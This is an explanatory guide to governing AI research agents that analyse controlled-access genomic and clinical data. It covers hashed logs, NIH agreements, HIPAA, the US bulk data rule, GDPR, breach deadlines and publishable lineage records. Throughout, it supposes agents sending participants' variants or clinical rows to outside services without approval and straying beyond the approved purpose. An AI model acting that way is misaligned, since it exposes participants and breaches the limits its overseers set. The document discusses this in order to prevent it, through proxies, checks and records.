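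Deletion conflicts with hash chaining. If a participant withdraws and the laboratory removes their details from an old entry, the chain fails verification. One solution is to keep each entry's text in a separate file and chain only its hash. The laboratory can then delete the text and leave the hash in place.

A hash can still reveal a short text. A modern graphics card can hash all 9.3 billion possible single-letter genetic variants in under a minute, so anyone who has the hash of one variant could identify it by finding the match. To prevent this, the laboratory should add a long random number to each text before hashing it, and delete the number together with the text. This matters most for hashes on a public blockchain, which the laboratory can't delete.

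Searching the log can also disclose data. Flowcept, the software behind PROV-AGENT, includes an agent that answers plain-language questions about the log. If that agent used a hosted model, a researcher who asked which participants a leak had exposed might send those participants' details to the outside company running the model.

### Recording a disclosure and preventing one

Stopping an agent from sending data takes a control that acts before the request leaves, such as the proxy or labels that block a call. A provenance record can't do this. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running agents in which the record flags missing evidence but never counts as authorisation. A laboratory should follow the same rule, because a log showing that the annotation service accepted participants' variants last week doesn't mean that the data agreement allowed it.

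The record is still useful after a leak, but only if someone reads it, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare breach showed. A laboratory could run a simple program inside the sandbox that compares outgoing requests with the clinical table and pauses the agent when it finds a match. If the program checks each request after it is sent, the first participant's details would still leak, but the program could stop the agent before it sent those of the other 149.

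## Legal and contractual limits on where the data may go

When the laboratory's agent sends 12 variants to the outside annotation service, the laboratory is passing participants' data to another organisation. Whether it may do so depends on who runs the service, in what role, from which country and under what agreement. The agent can send the data without having read any of the documents where these details are recorded.

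The documents also differ in legal force. Laws such as HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, apply whether or not the laboratory has signed anything. A data access agreement is a contract that binds only those who sign it, but it is often stricter than the law, and the data's custodian can enforce it by cutting off access. This contract matters most for the invented study. Guidance, such as an agency's answers to frequently asked questions, explains how the agency interprets its own rules.

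### What NIH's agreement allows

Suppose the 150 exomes came from dbGaP, a repository run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The laboratory would have signed NIH's Data Use Certification Agreement, whose current version applies to data accessed since 25 January 2025. The agreement bars users from distributing the data, or anything derived from them, to anyone not identified in the approved request, unless NIH agrees in writing. Its examples of derived data include single nucleotide polymorphisms (single-letter variants).

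Sending variants to the annotation service therefore breaks the agreement if the request doesn't name the service, even without an age or a symptom attached. Although most variants already appear in public databases, the laboratory's list shows which ones these participants carry, and the laboratory could only have learned that from the controlled data.

The agreement allows outside computing. If the repository asks for a Cloud Use Statement, the laboratory submits one that names the provider, its security standard and what it will do. NIH (2024) requires users to protect the data according to NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard with roughly 100 requirements covering areas such as access control and incident response, and to attest that any outside system also complies. Users abroad who can't meet this standard may use the international standards ISO 27001 and 27002.

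NIH first applied this standard to its genomic repositories. Since 25 February 2026, the standard has covered downloads from every controlled-access repository that NIH designates, according to the USC Department of Contracts and Grants' *NIH Security Best Practices for Users of NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026). COGR's *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) reports that NIH lets institutions deviate from certain controls.

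### Prompts to a hosted model

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NOT-OD-25-081), issued in March 2025, warns that entering controlled-access data into "public generative AI tools (e.g., third party tools)" breaks the agreement. If the laboratory's agent runs on an ordinary account with a model company, printing five rows of the clinical table is enough to break it.

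The notice is less clear about a private model service under contract. "Public" suggests a tool that anyone can use, while "third party" could mean any outside company. A contracted service is arguably allowed, because users can name a "third-party IT system" in their request, and a hosted model fits the agreement's broad definition of one. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), which covers people who build software around the data, also separates such systems from partners who need their own approval. However, the 2025 notice makes no exception for contracted services. It seems more likely than not that they are allowed, but a laboratory should name the model service in its request and get written approval before relying on it.

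Under the notice, NIH also treats a generative model developed with controlled-access data as derived data, so users may share it only with approved collaborators and can't keep it after the project closes. If a company trained its own model on the agent's prompts, the laboratory probably couldn't retrieve or destroy that model, so the contract with the company has to prohibit training.

When NIH asked for public comment, it called these limits on models a temporary pause and promised further guidance. No revision seems to have appeared. In December, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy on controlled-access data, along with changes to its genomic policy. Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes still described the proposals as under consideration in late November 2026, so the 2025 notice on models remains the rule to follow.

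### The usual terms, and who counts as a user

NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) sets standard terms for its repositories, and other custodians use similar ones. UK Biobank also forbade users to take out participants' records, for example, though that didn't prevent the Xianyu listings. Nearly every term is harder to keep when an agent does the work:

| Term | Usual requirement | Difficulty with an agent |
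|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only the research described in the request | The agent may follow an interesting lead outside it |
| People | Approved researchers and staff they supervise | An agent is neither |
| Onward transfer | None without written approval | Any outside tool call may be a transfer |
| Identification | No attempt to identify or contact participants | A search for similar cases may find a participant's published case report |
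| Security | A named standard | Logs, notes and prompts all hold copies |
| Close-out | Destroy the data | The laboratory has to find those copies |

Under NIH's agreement, the approved users are the lead investigator, other key people named in the request, and the trainees, employees and contractors working under their oversight. An agent is probably best understood as a tool, like a statistics package, and the researcher who runs it as the user. On that reading, anything the agent sends counts as sent by the researcher, including requests the researcher never saw.

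This reading creates a practical problem, because an agent presumably can't get its own repository account. According to its *Strengthening Trust and Leadership*, NIH is strengthening its checks on users' identities with services such as Login.gov and ID.me, which verify people. A researcher would have to download the approved data for the agent, as in the redesigned study.

One of the terms is also federal law. NIH's repositories hold data under a Certificate of Confidentiality, which prohibits disclosing participants' identifiable, sensitive information to people unconnected with the research, with exceptions such as the participant's consent. The prohibition binds approved users even if NIH doesn't fund them. Under section 301(d) of the Public Health Service Act, information is identifiable if there is even a very small risk that someone could combine it with other sources to deduce whose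 it is, so exomes could easily qualify even without names.

### HIPAA

HIPAA applies to health care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, and it doesn't cover de-identified data. It therefore probably doesn't apply to the 150 exomes, but it would apply if the university's hospital added ten of its own patients to the study.

The hospital could de-identify those patients' records in two ways. The first, called Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and addresses. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify anyone. The second is to have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

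Safe Harbor works poorly for genomes. Its list of identifiers doesn't mention DNA sequences, and it is debatable whether a genome falls under the list's final catch-all for any other unique identifying characteristic. A request about a 14-year-old girl with seizures, hearing loss and two very rare variants contains nothing on the list, unless the variants fall under the catch-all. Yet those two variants may be enough to single out one person. An expert's assessment would at least have to consider that risk.

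A limited data set is a middle option in which the hospital removes names and other direct identifiers but can keep dates, towns and postcodes, and the recipient signs a data use agreement. The recipient must ensure that any "agents" it gives the data to accept the same restrictions. In the regulation, "agents" means people or companies acting for the recipient. Software can't accept restrictions, so the company that hosts the model would have to.

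A company that handles identifiable patient information on the hospital's behalf is generally a business associate and must sign an agreement that limits how it uses the information and requires it to report breaches. Federal guidance applies this rule even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted data and has no key. An agreement with the model's host doesn't cover an annotation service that the agent contacts. It also doesn't authorise the research itself, which normally needs each patient's written permission or a waiver from a review board.

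### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The Justice Department's rule, 28 CFR Part 202, is meant to protect national security more than privacy. It restricts deals that give certain countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of Americans' data. The department's *Data Security Program* (2025) lists the countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The main prohibitions took effect on 8 April 2025, and duties to audit and report certain transactions followed on 6 October. Part 202 was still in the official code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*.

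The rule applies only above a "bulk" threshold. For human genomic data, this is more than 100 US persons, according to the copy of the regulation in ReadRegs' *Title 28*. For other molecular data, such as protein measurements, it is more than 1,000. Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule* puts the threshold for health data at 10,000, though it misstates the genomic one as "100 or more". The clinical table alone would be far below the health data threshold, but the 150 exomes are above the genomic one. A list of variants probably counts as genomic data too, because the definition includes a subset of a person's genetic sequence.

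The limit applies to the total data passed between the same two parties over 12 months, so sending it in small pieces doesn't necessarily keep the total below the limit. If the agent sent eight new participants' variants a month, it would send at most 96 in a year, but at nine a month it would reach 108. An agent that sends all 150 in one afternoon exceeds the limit at the 101st. Deliberately slowing down to stay below the limit could violate a separate ban on evasion.

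The rule may still cover data de-identified to HIPAA's standard, according to Healthcare Law Insights (2026), and Occidental College says the same of anonymised and encrypted data. The Justice Department says the rule has no exception for data from people who consent.

For most kinds of data, a US organisation can still hire a supplier in one of the six countries if it meets federal security requirements. Section 202.303 prohibits this for bulk genomic data. The laboratory would break the rule if it paid a company in China to annotate the exomes, however well the company protected the data.

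The rule covers supplier arrangements that involve payment "or other consideration", meaning something else of value. A free public API may fall outside it, but the data the laboratory hands over could count as consideration, so a laboratory would be unwise to assume that the rule doesn't apply.

University of Washington's *Exempt Data Transactions* lists the rule's exemptions, which run from section 202.501 to 202.511 and include personal messages and travel. Section 202.504 exempts work done under a federal grant, so a laboratory with NIH funding may be outside the rule for that project. However, NIH's own agreement still forbids the transfer, and NIH has barred institutions in the same countries from its controlled-access data (NIH, 2025). Privately funded research has no general exemption, though some regulated drug and device studies are exempt.

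Coverage depends on ownership as well as location, so a service run from Singapore is covered if owners in a listed country hold at least half of it. Transfers between US persons generally fall outside the rule, unless the government has specifically designated the recipient. The rule applies only if the laboratory acted "knowingly", which includes cases where it reasonably should have known. A laboratory that lets its agent choose services from a public registry, where hundreds of servers have moved to a different host, may struggle to argue that it couldn't have known who received the data.

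The rule concerns who can access the data, not where a model came from. A laboratory can run a Chinese model such as GLM 5.3 on its own server without giving anyone in China access to the exomes.

### European participants

Suppose a German hospital adds 40 patients to the study. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then applies to the hospital, and the GDPR's conditions still apply to the data after it is sent to the United States. The GDPR treats health and genetic data as special categories, which nobody may process without a specific justification, such as explicit consent or a law that permits research with safeguards.

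The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. A model company can be a processor if its contract limits it to those instructions and gives the controller a say over subcontractors. If the company uses prompts to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal justification.

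Sending the data outside Europe requires a further safeguard. Some US companies have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which lets them receive European data. Universities usually can't join, because the framework is open only to organisations that certain US regulators oversee. The hospital and the laboratory would probably use standard contractual clauses, which are terms approved by the European Commission, and assess whether US law undermines them. The clauses limit when the laboratory can pass the data on. If its agent sends the data to a service in another country, that is a further transfer, and the hospital may not know about it.

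These rules may not apply to a recipient of coded data. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and given some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data aren't automatically personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But it also held that the board's duty to tell the commenters who would receive their data depended on whether the board itself could identify them when it collected the comments, which it could.

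The ruling could help an annotation service, which may have no way to tell whose variants it receives. It helps the hospital much less, because the hospital holds the key to the codes and the data therefore remain personal in its hands. The hospital must then tell patients who will receive their data, or at least what kinds of recipient, which it can hardly do if an agent picks its services during the analysis. The argument that a recipient can't identify anyone is also weaker for genomes than for written comments. The case arose under a parallel law for EU institutions, but the court interprets the two laws consistently.

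In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. A laboratory that wants to rely on the ruling should check whether the definition has changed.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is an EU law that will give researchers a common way to request health records from across Europe. It entered into force on 26 March 2025, but its research rules won't apply until 26 March 2029 for most kinds of data and 26 March 2031 for genomic data.

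Public bodies will issue permits to use the data, and researchers will analyse it in secure processing environments, the EU's version of secure research environments. Researchers will be able to download only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics. The bodies that manage access must generally keep personal data in the EU or in a country whose data protection the European Commission has recognised as adequate. An agent working in a secure processing environment therefore couldn't send a patient's record to an outside model as an ordinary prompt.

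The law limits access to "authorised natural persons" listed in the permit. This probably means that a listed researcher may run an agent as a tool, as under NIH's agreement, but the wording is ambiguous. A literal reading could exclude agents altogether, because they aren't natural persons. The Commission could clarify this in the detailed technical requirements for the environments, which it must set by March 2027.

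### Three destinations compared

Suppose the study now combines the 150 exomes, the university hospital's ten patients and the German hospital's 40. The laboratory could send data to a model on its own server, to a contracted model in the United States, or to an API run from China:

| | Model inside the institution | Contracted US cloud model | API run from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH agreement (150 exomes) | Allowed on a compliant server | Probably allowed if NIH approves the named service | Prohibited |
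| HIPAA (10 patients) | No outside recipient | Business associate agreement | The same, since HIPAA doesn't ban foreign suppliers |
| Bulk data rule (US participants) | Doesn't apply | Generally doesn't apply | Prohibited if paid, unless exempt; unclear if free |
| GDPR (40 patients) | Covered by the transfer to the laboratory | Processor contract and safeguards for passing data on | Same safeguards, but very hard to satisfy |

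The first option is the simplest, though the laboratory still has to secure the server and keep to the approved purpose. NIH's agreement alone rules out the last option. European regulators are also strict about access to data from China. In 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, largely because TikTok let staff in China access European users' data without showing that the data had equivalent protection there.

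The contracted model takes more work than the other options. Its contract should forbid training on prompts, set a short retention period, and list the subcontractors and the locations of the computers. It should also cover remote MCP servers, whose operators may not have signed any agreement. An agent that uses three outside services needs suitable terms with all three, however good the model's contract is.

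Institutions add their own rules. University of Washington's *NIH Controlled Access Data* (2025) requires an IT director to confirm that an outside environment is compliant before a researcher can request NIH data. Columbia University's medical centre (CUIMC) lists the AI tools that researchers can use and warns them not to assume that a tool offered by the wider university is cleared for patient information. These rules can be stricter than the law, and they are often the only ones that mention AI tools by name.

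A laboratory can use its outbound proxy to enforce its legal review. For each permitted host, it could record the operator, the country, the agreement, the kinds of data the agreement covers and the date the agreement expires. The proxy would refuse any host with a missing entry or an expired agreement.

### Reporting a disclosure

If the agent sends data somewhere it shouldn't, the laboratory may have to report the same event to several authorities on different timetables:

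| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIH agreement | Someone identifies the incident | 24 hours to notify NIH, then three business days for a written report |
| GDPR | The controller becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| HIPAA | The hospital discovers the breach, or should have | 60 days at most to notify patients |

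NIH's deadline comes from a contract and the other two come from law. Under the GDPR, the hospital must also tell patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high. HIPAA requires a report to the federal government within the same 60 days if a breach affects 500 people or more. For smaller breaches, including one of the ten patients' records, the hospital can wait until 60 days after the end of the calendar year. NIH's deadline is so short that a laboratory needs to know in advance whom to call.

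HIPAA presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless the hospital shows a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital has to consider what the data contained, who received them, whether anyone viewed them and how far it has reduced the risk. If the agent sent a patient's details to the annotation service, the hospital may be able to show a low probability of compromise with the exact text of the request and a credible assurance that the service deleted it unread. Without the text, the hospital can't establish what the data contained.

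It is less clear when the 60-day notification period starts if only the agent's log records the breach. HIPAA treats a breach as discovered when a member of the hospital's workforce or its legal agent knows of it, and software is neither, so a log entry alone doesn't start the period. But HIPAA also treats the hospital as knowing whatever it would have learned through reasonable diligence. If the log recorded the disclosure plainly and nobody read it for two months, the deadline may already have passed.

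## Data lineage that can be published

The log that helps a laboratory report a leak contains too much about study participants to be published. Readers still need the study's data lineage, the path from the source data through each transformation to the published result, to judge how far to trust that result. No single law, funder's policy or journal rule seems to require a laboratory to publish the full lineage of an agent-assisted study. NIH and the journals each ask for parts of it, and drug regulators require a very detailed version that they inspect in private.

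### What NIH expects

NIH's data management and sharing policy comes closest to a general duty. The policy (NIH, 2020) took effect in January 2023 and applies to all NIH-funded research that generates scientific data. Applicants submit a plan for managing and sharing their data, and the approved plan becomes a condition of the award. The plan covers metadata, the information that makes data interpretable and reusable, and NIH's examples include "data provenance" and "data transformations".

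Each plan sets out which data and metadata the laboratory will share. NIH expects researchers to share as much as is appropriate, but it accepts legal, ethical and technical reasons for sharing less. Its definition of scientific data also excludes laboratory notebooks and preliminary analyses, and most of an agent's log probably falls into those categories. A laboratory could comply while publishing only a short description of how it got from the exomes to its results.

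The current form makes it easy for applicants to forget lineage. For applications due since 25 May 2026, NIH (2026) requires a format with seven elements, most of them yes-or-no questions. None covers software, provenance or AI, whereas the previous format had a section on tools, software and code. NIH made the change because many plans were too long and contained irrelevant detail. All active awards that generate scientific data will move to the new format in fiscal year 2027, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026). According to the notice, the policy hasn't changed, so the broad definition of metadata still applies.

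The form allows 300 words to explain any limits on sharing. The laboratory in the invented study could write that it will publish its code and summary tables but share lists of participants' variants only through the repository. If it later finds that the agent's records reveal more than expected, it can change the plan without asking first. Since October 2026, researchers have reported such changes in their annual progress reports.

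### What journals ask for

Many journals require a data availability statement, which tells readers where the data are and how to get them. The data don't have to be public. For the 150 exomes, the statement could give the repository's name, the data set's accession number and the procedure for requesting access.

Journals' rules on AI are newer and vary more. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* tells authors to describe, in both the cover letter and the paper, how they used AI, and warns that failing to do so may count as misconduct. It doesn't ask for prompts or logs.

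Other editors want more detail. EASE strongly recommends that authors disclose any use of AI to collect, clean, analyse or interpret data (*Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication*, 2024). *The Lancet* tells authors to keep their prompts and include them where applicable, according to Editage's *2026 Lancet AI Guidelines*. A Philippine ear, nose and throat journal requires the full prompt that generated the results, the date and time of the query, and the tool's version (PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*). *Reporting guideline for the use of Generative Artificial intelligence tools*, a nine-item checklist by 51 experts from 26 countries, includes prompting techniques and data privacy.

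A request for the full prompt makes sense if a researcher has asked a chatbot one question, but an agent's run may have 24 prompts, some containing rows of the clinical table. Another journal's instructions, *Information Note to Authors on the Use of AI in Article Preparation*, ask for methods detailed enough to reproduce and tell authors to leave out identifiable patient information. An author whose prompts contain patients' records can't meet the first requirement by including those prompts in full. The laboratory could instead publish the researcher's goal and the agent's standing instructions, and explain to the editor why it is withholding the rest.

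### When the work goes to a regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much stricter rules on records, but they give access to inspectors rather than to the public. Its 1997 regulation on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require and to those that companies submit to the agency. Systems covered by Part 11 must keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail showing who created, changed or deleted a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry.

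The invented study is academic and doesn't support an FDA application, so Part 11 doesn't apply. That could change if a company relied on the study's records in an application for a new drug.

Inspectors often judge records by the ALCOA principles, which FDA uses in its guidance on data integrity. They were written for people, but they work well for agents:

| Principle | What it requires of an agent's record |
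|---|---|
| Attributable | Each entry shows whether the researcher or the agent acted, and which model version the agent used |
| Legible | A reviewer can still read the record years later without the original software |
| Contemporaneous | Software writes each entry as the action happens, not from the agent's later summary |
| Original | The laboratory keeps the model's actual response rather than a paraphrase |
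| Accurate | The entry agrees with other evidence, such as the outbound proxy's log |

An agent that uses the researcher's own account fails the first test.

Clinical trials also follow ICH E6(R3), the current international standard for good clinical practice. Regulators and industry agreed on it in January 2025, the European Union began applying it that July, and FDA published it as guidance in September. Under its data governance section, trial sponsors, investigators and the companies that work for them should keep metadata and audit trails that make important data traceable from collection to analysis. A sponsor that hands part of this work to a contractor remains responsible for it, presumably including work by the contractor's AI agent.

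FDA's main guidance on AI evidence for drugs is a nonbinding draft from January 2025, and a sponsor should check whether FDA has since finalised it. The draft describes seven steps for showing that a model is credible enough for a particular use, including making a plan, testing the model and producing a written report of the results. It doesn't cover drug discovery, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that only suggests which gene causes a disease. In January 2026 FDA and the European Medicines Agency published joint principles for AI in drug development, under which companies should document their data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions.

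### What to record, and who may see it

The most practical list of what to record is in the US Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, written for teams in the Genesis Mission, a government programme that connects supercomputers, AI and experiments. A university laboratory outside the programme doesn't have to follow the list, but it covers nearly everything that the journals and NIH ask for. The table sorts the list's items for the invented study.

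| Item | Public | Approved users only | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version, dates of use | Nothing further | Account details |
| Software | Code, package and tool versions | Code with values copied from the data | Passwords and keys |
| Instructions | The researcher's goal, standing instructions | Full prompts, including printed data | Prompts that contain a key |
| Permissions | Which tools and kinds of website the agent could use | Nothing further | Exact network rules |
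| Data source | Repository, accession number, release | Code numbers of the participants included | Any key that links codes to names |
| Transformations | Filter rules, checked summary counts | The list of 312 rare variants | Nothing further |
| Actions | Types of step and their order | Full tool calls and their times | Login details in a call |
| Approvals and refusals | What needed approval, and how often a person refused | The text of each request | Reviewers' contact details |
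| Errors | Number and type | Full error messages | Messages that contain a key |
| Tests and human review | Methods and overall results | Checks of individual records | Nothing further |
| Time and cost | Totals | Nothing further | Billing details |

Passwords and keys should never enter the log. The Department of Energy also warns against keeping unrestricted copies of sensitive prompts, and it accepts "versioned instructions" in place of recorded prompts. Such instructions suit a public record, but the laboratory needs the full prompts to investigate a leak.

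The files in the middle column count as derived data, so NIH's limits on sharing apply to them too. The laboratory can't email them to researchers just because they have access to the exomes. It should ask the repository to accept the files and release them under the same conditions as the exomes, or get NIH's written approval.

Even the public column needs an output check. Lineage records often give the number of participants before and after each step, which makes differencing easy. Publishing only the final counts avoids this.

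### RO-Crate

RO-Crate is a common format for packaging research files with a description of where they came from. A crate is a folder with a text file, ro-crate-metadata.json, that lists the data, code, people and actions involved and connects them, much as PROV does. The file can also describe data outside the folder, so a laboratory can publish a crate that points to controlled-access exomes without including them.

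The current version of RO-Crate is 1.3, released in June 2026. A crate written for version 1.2 needs changes to only two fields, according to *Announcing RO-Crate 1.3* (Chadwick, 2026). The project is working on version 2. Alnasir points to an extension, Workflow Run RO-Crate, which packages the record of a particular run with its inputs, outputs and code. Several workflow systems already support it.

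Five Safes RO-Crate adapts the format for secure research environments. Under the specification from the UK project TRE-FX, a crate accompanies a request from start to finish:

1. A researcher submits a crate that names the workflow, the project and the person making the request.
2. The environment checks the files and removes any approvals that the researcher included, because those could be forged.
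3. A person or program confirms that the project may run this workflow.
4. The environment runs the workflow and adds the times and results to the crate.
5. A person or program checks the results for sensitive data. If they fail, the environment must not return them.

The finished crate shows who asked for the analysis, who approved it and whether someone checked the output. According to DARE UK's *Five Safes RO-Crate*, the format still needs testing in practice, and five UK projects will examine it. *Package {dsROCrate}* describes software that creates these crates for audits, though running it requires audit or administrator permissions.

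Research agents don't fit the Five Safes format well because it assumes the researcher chose the workflow in advance. TRE-FX recommends checking each workflow against a list of approved ones, but an agent writes new code as it goes. Federated Analytics, a British programme, is extending the format to cover any computation. In the meantime, the laboratory could let the agent explore, then save its final script as a fixed workflow for the environment to approve and run.

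The resulting crate would describe a clean run with no prompts in it, which makes it much easier to publish. But it would hide the analyses that the agent tried and abandoned. If an agent tests 40 independent ideas and all of them are wrong, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance threshold is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

Readers therefore need to know how many analyses the agent ran, even if they can't see each one.

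### A sample record

The following record describes the filtering step in the invented study. It leaves out the header with the format's version, the entries for the two people, and the web addresses that a real crate uses as codes for some terms.

```json
{"@graph": [
  {"@id": "./", "@type": "Dataset",
   "name": "Rare-variant study: public lineage",
   "hasPart": [{"@id": "filter.py"}, {"@id": "summary.csv"}],
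   "mentions": [{"@id": "#write-script"}, {"@id": "#filter-run"},
                {"@id": "#output-check"}]},

  {"@id": "#exomes", "@type": "Dataset",
   "name": "150 exomes, repository release 2",
   "conditionsOfAccess": "Approved users only"},

  {"@id": "#research-agent", "@type": "SoftwareApplication",
   "name": "Research agent with local model", "version": "3.1"},

  {"@id": "#write-script", "@type": "CreateAction",
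   "agent": {"@id": "#researcher"},
   "instrument": {"@id": "#research-agent"},
   "result": {"@id": "filter.py"}},

  {"@id": "#filter-run", "@type": "CreateAction",
   "agent": {"@id": "#researcher"},
   "instrument": {"@id": "filter.py"},
   "object": {"@id": "#exomes"},
   "result": {"@id": "summary.csv"},
   "endTime": "2026-11-12T15:04:00Z"},

  {"@id": "#output-check", "@type": "AssessAction",
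   "additionalType": "DisclosureCheck",
   "agent": {"@id": "#data-manager"},
   "object": {"@id": "./"},
   "actionStatus": "CompletedActionStatus"}
]}
```

A reader can start at the summary table and trace it back to the filter run, the script and the exomes. The record names the researcher as the "agent" responsible for each step and lists the AI agent as an instrument. This matches the usual reading of data agreements, under which the researcher is responsible for what the AI agent does. The last entry shows that a data manager checked the whole package before release.

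The crate contains no participant's data, but someone with approved access can request release 2 of the exomes and run the same script.

### Why a hashed birth date is easy to recover

A laboratory might want its public lineage to show that two records concern the same person without revealing who that is. It could replace an identifying detail with its hash, but if the detail is predictable, an attacker can hash every possibility and look for a match, as with the hash of a single variant. TRE-FX recommends hashing sensitive identifiers in file names but warns that predictable ones, such as "patient-456", remain vulnerable.

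Dates of birth are almost as easy. Suppose the public record replaces the birth date of each of the university hospital's ten patients with a hash. A century contains only about 36,500 days. At 100,000 guesses a second, a modest speed for a laptop, an attacker could hash them all in under half a second and look up each patient's date. A stronger hash function wouldn't help much, because the attacker tries every possible input instead of reversing the function.

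Combining several details in one hash adds little protection. Birth date, sex and one of 1,000 postcode areas give 73 million combinations, which would take about 12 minutes to test at the same speed.

As with log entries, the solution is to add a long secret random value, s, before hashing. The record then contains

h(s ‖ x).

If s has 128 bits, an attacker who doesn't know it faces 2¹²⁸ × 36,500, or about 10⁴³, combinations. The value has to stay secret, because publishing it next to a hashed birth date would leave the attacker with only 36,500 guesses again. This makes s different from the random "salt" that websites often store next to each hashed password, which stops attackers from using one precomputed list against every user.

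Even if the laboratory keeps the secret value safe, using the same one for every record produces identical codes for identical details. In a study with 90 women and 60 men, a hashed column for sex contains one code 90 times and another 60 times, so anyone who knows the study's make-up can tell which code means which sex. Using a different secret for each record prevents this, but then the codes can't be used to match records about the same person, which is their purpose.

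To check a code, someone outside the laboratory must learn both the secret and the date. If a shared secret leaks years later, anyone who has it can easily recover every date from copies that the laboratory can't withdraw. Other parts of the record, such as a very rare genetic variant, may also identify someone even when the birth date is hidden.

It is usually better to leave out the birth date and give each participant a random code number that isn't calculated from anything about them. An attacker then has nothing to guess, though whoever holds the list linking numbers to people still has to protect it.

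### Reproducibility without a public log

Kotevska and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't treat a public log as the goal. They call for "privacy-compatible reproducibility", in which each audience receives enough evidence to check the claims that concern it. In the invented study, this might mean three levels of access:

- **An auditor** from the data repository reads the full log inside the laboratory's secure environment.
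- **A journal reviewer** receives a hash of the log, or a cryptographic proof that it meets a stated rule. Such a proof could show that every outside request went to a permitted host without revealing any of the requests.
- **A future collaborator** receives the code and whatever data their own approval covers, so that they can rerun the permitted parts.

Kotevska and colleagues say that nobody has yet combined these parts into one design for agents, and that any such design needs testing for scientific accuracy as well as secrecy.

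The main objection to redacted lineage is that it is harder to verify. Alnasir's requirements for recording a model's decision include the exact input, which is often the part a laboratory has to remove. Suppose a bug in the filter script moved every gene name down one row before the model chose 12 of the 312 variants. Anyone reading the full prompt next to the original files could spot the error. A redacted prompt that says only "list of 312 variants" would hide it, and the hash would still match, because the log accurately records the wrong list the model received. A laboratory could also redact something only because it was embarrassing. Auditors should therefore choose for themselves which steps to inspect.

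This objection is strong for the model's choices but weaker for the rest of the analysis, because most of what a second researcher needs to rerun a script isn't sensitive. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose listed software could be installed. Of these, 1,203 ran without an error, and 879, or about 8%, reproduced the original result. The most common cause of failure was missing or unusable software libraries, and a laboratory can list the libraries its script needs without mentioning any participant.

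Agents don't reliably provide this information either. In the developers' own comparison, K-Dense BYOK's files included a record of the software environment for all 20 tasks, while those from Claude Science and Biomni Lab never did. Claude Science keeps such records inside the application, so a researcher may have them but not pass them on.

Controlled access also allows a check that doesn't depend on the redacted log. Another approved researcher can get the exomes from the repository, run the published script and compare the results. The numbers may differ slightly if a participant has since withdrawn. The model's choice of 12 variants is harder to repeat, but the researcher can instead annotate all 312 with a local copy of the reference data and see whether the same variant still looks most likely to cause the disease.
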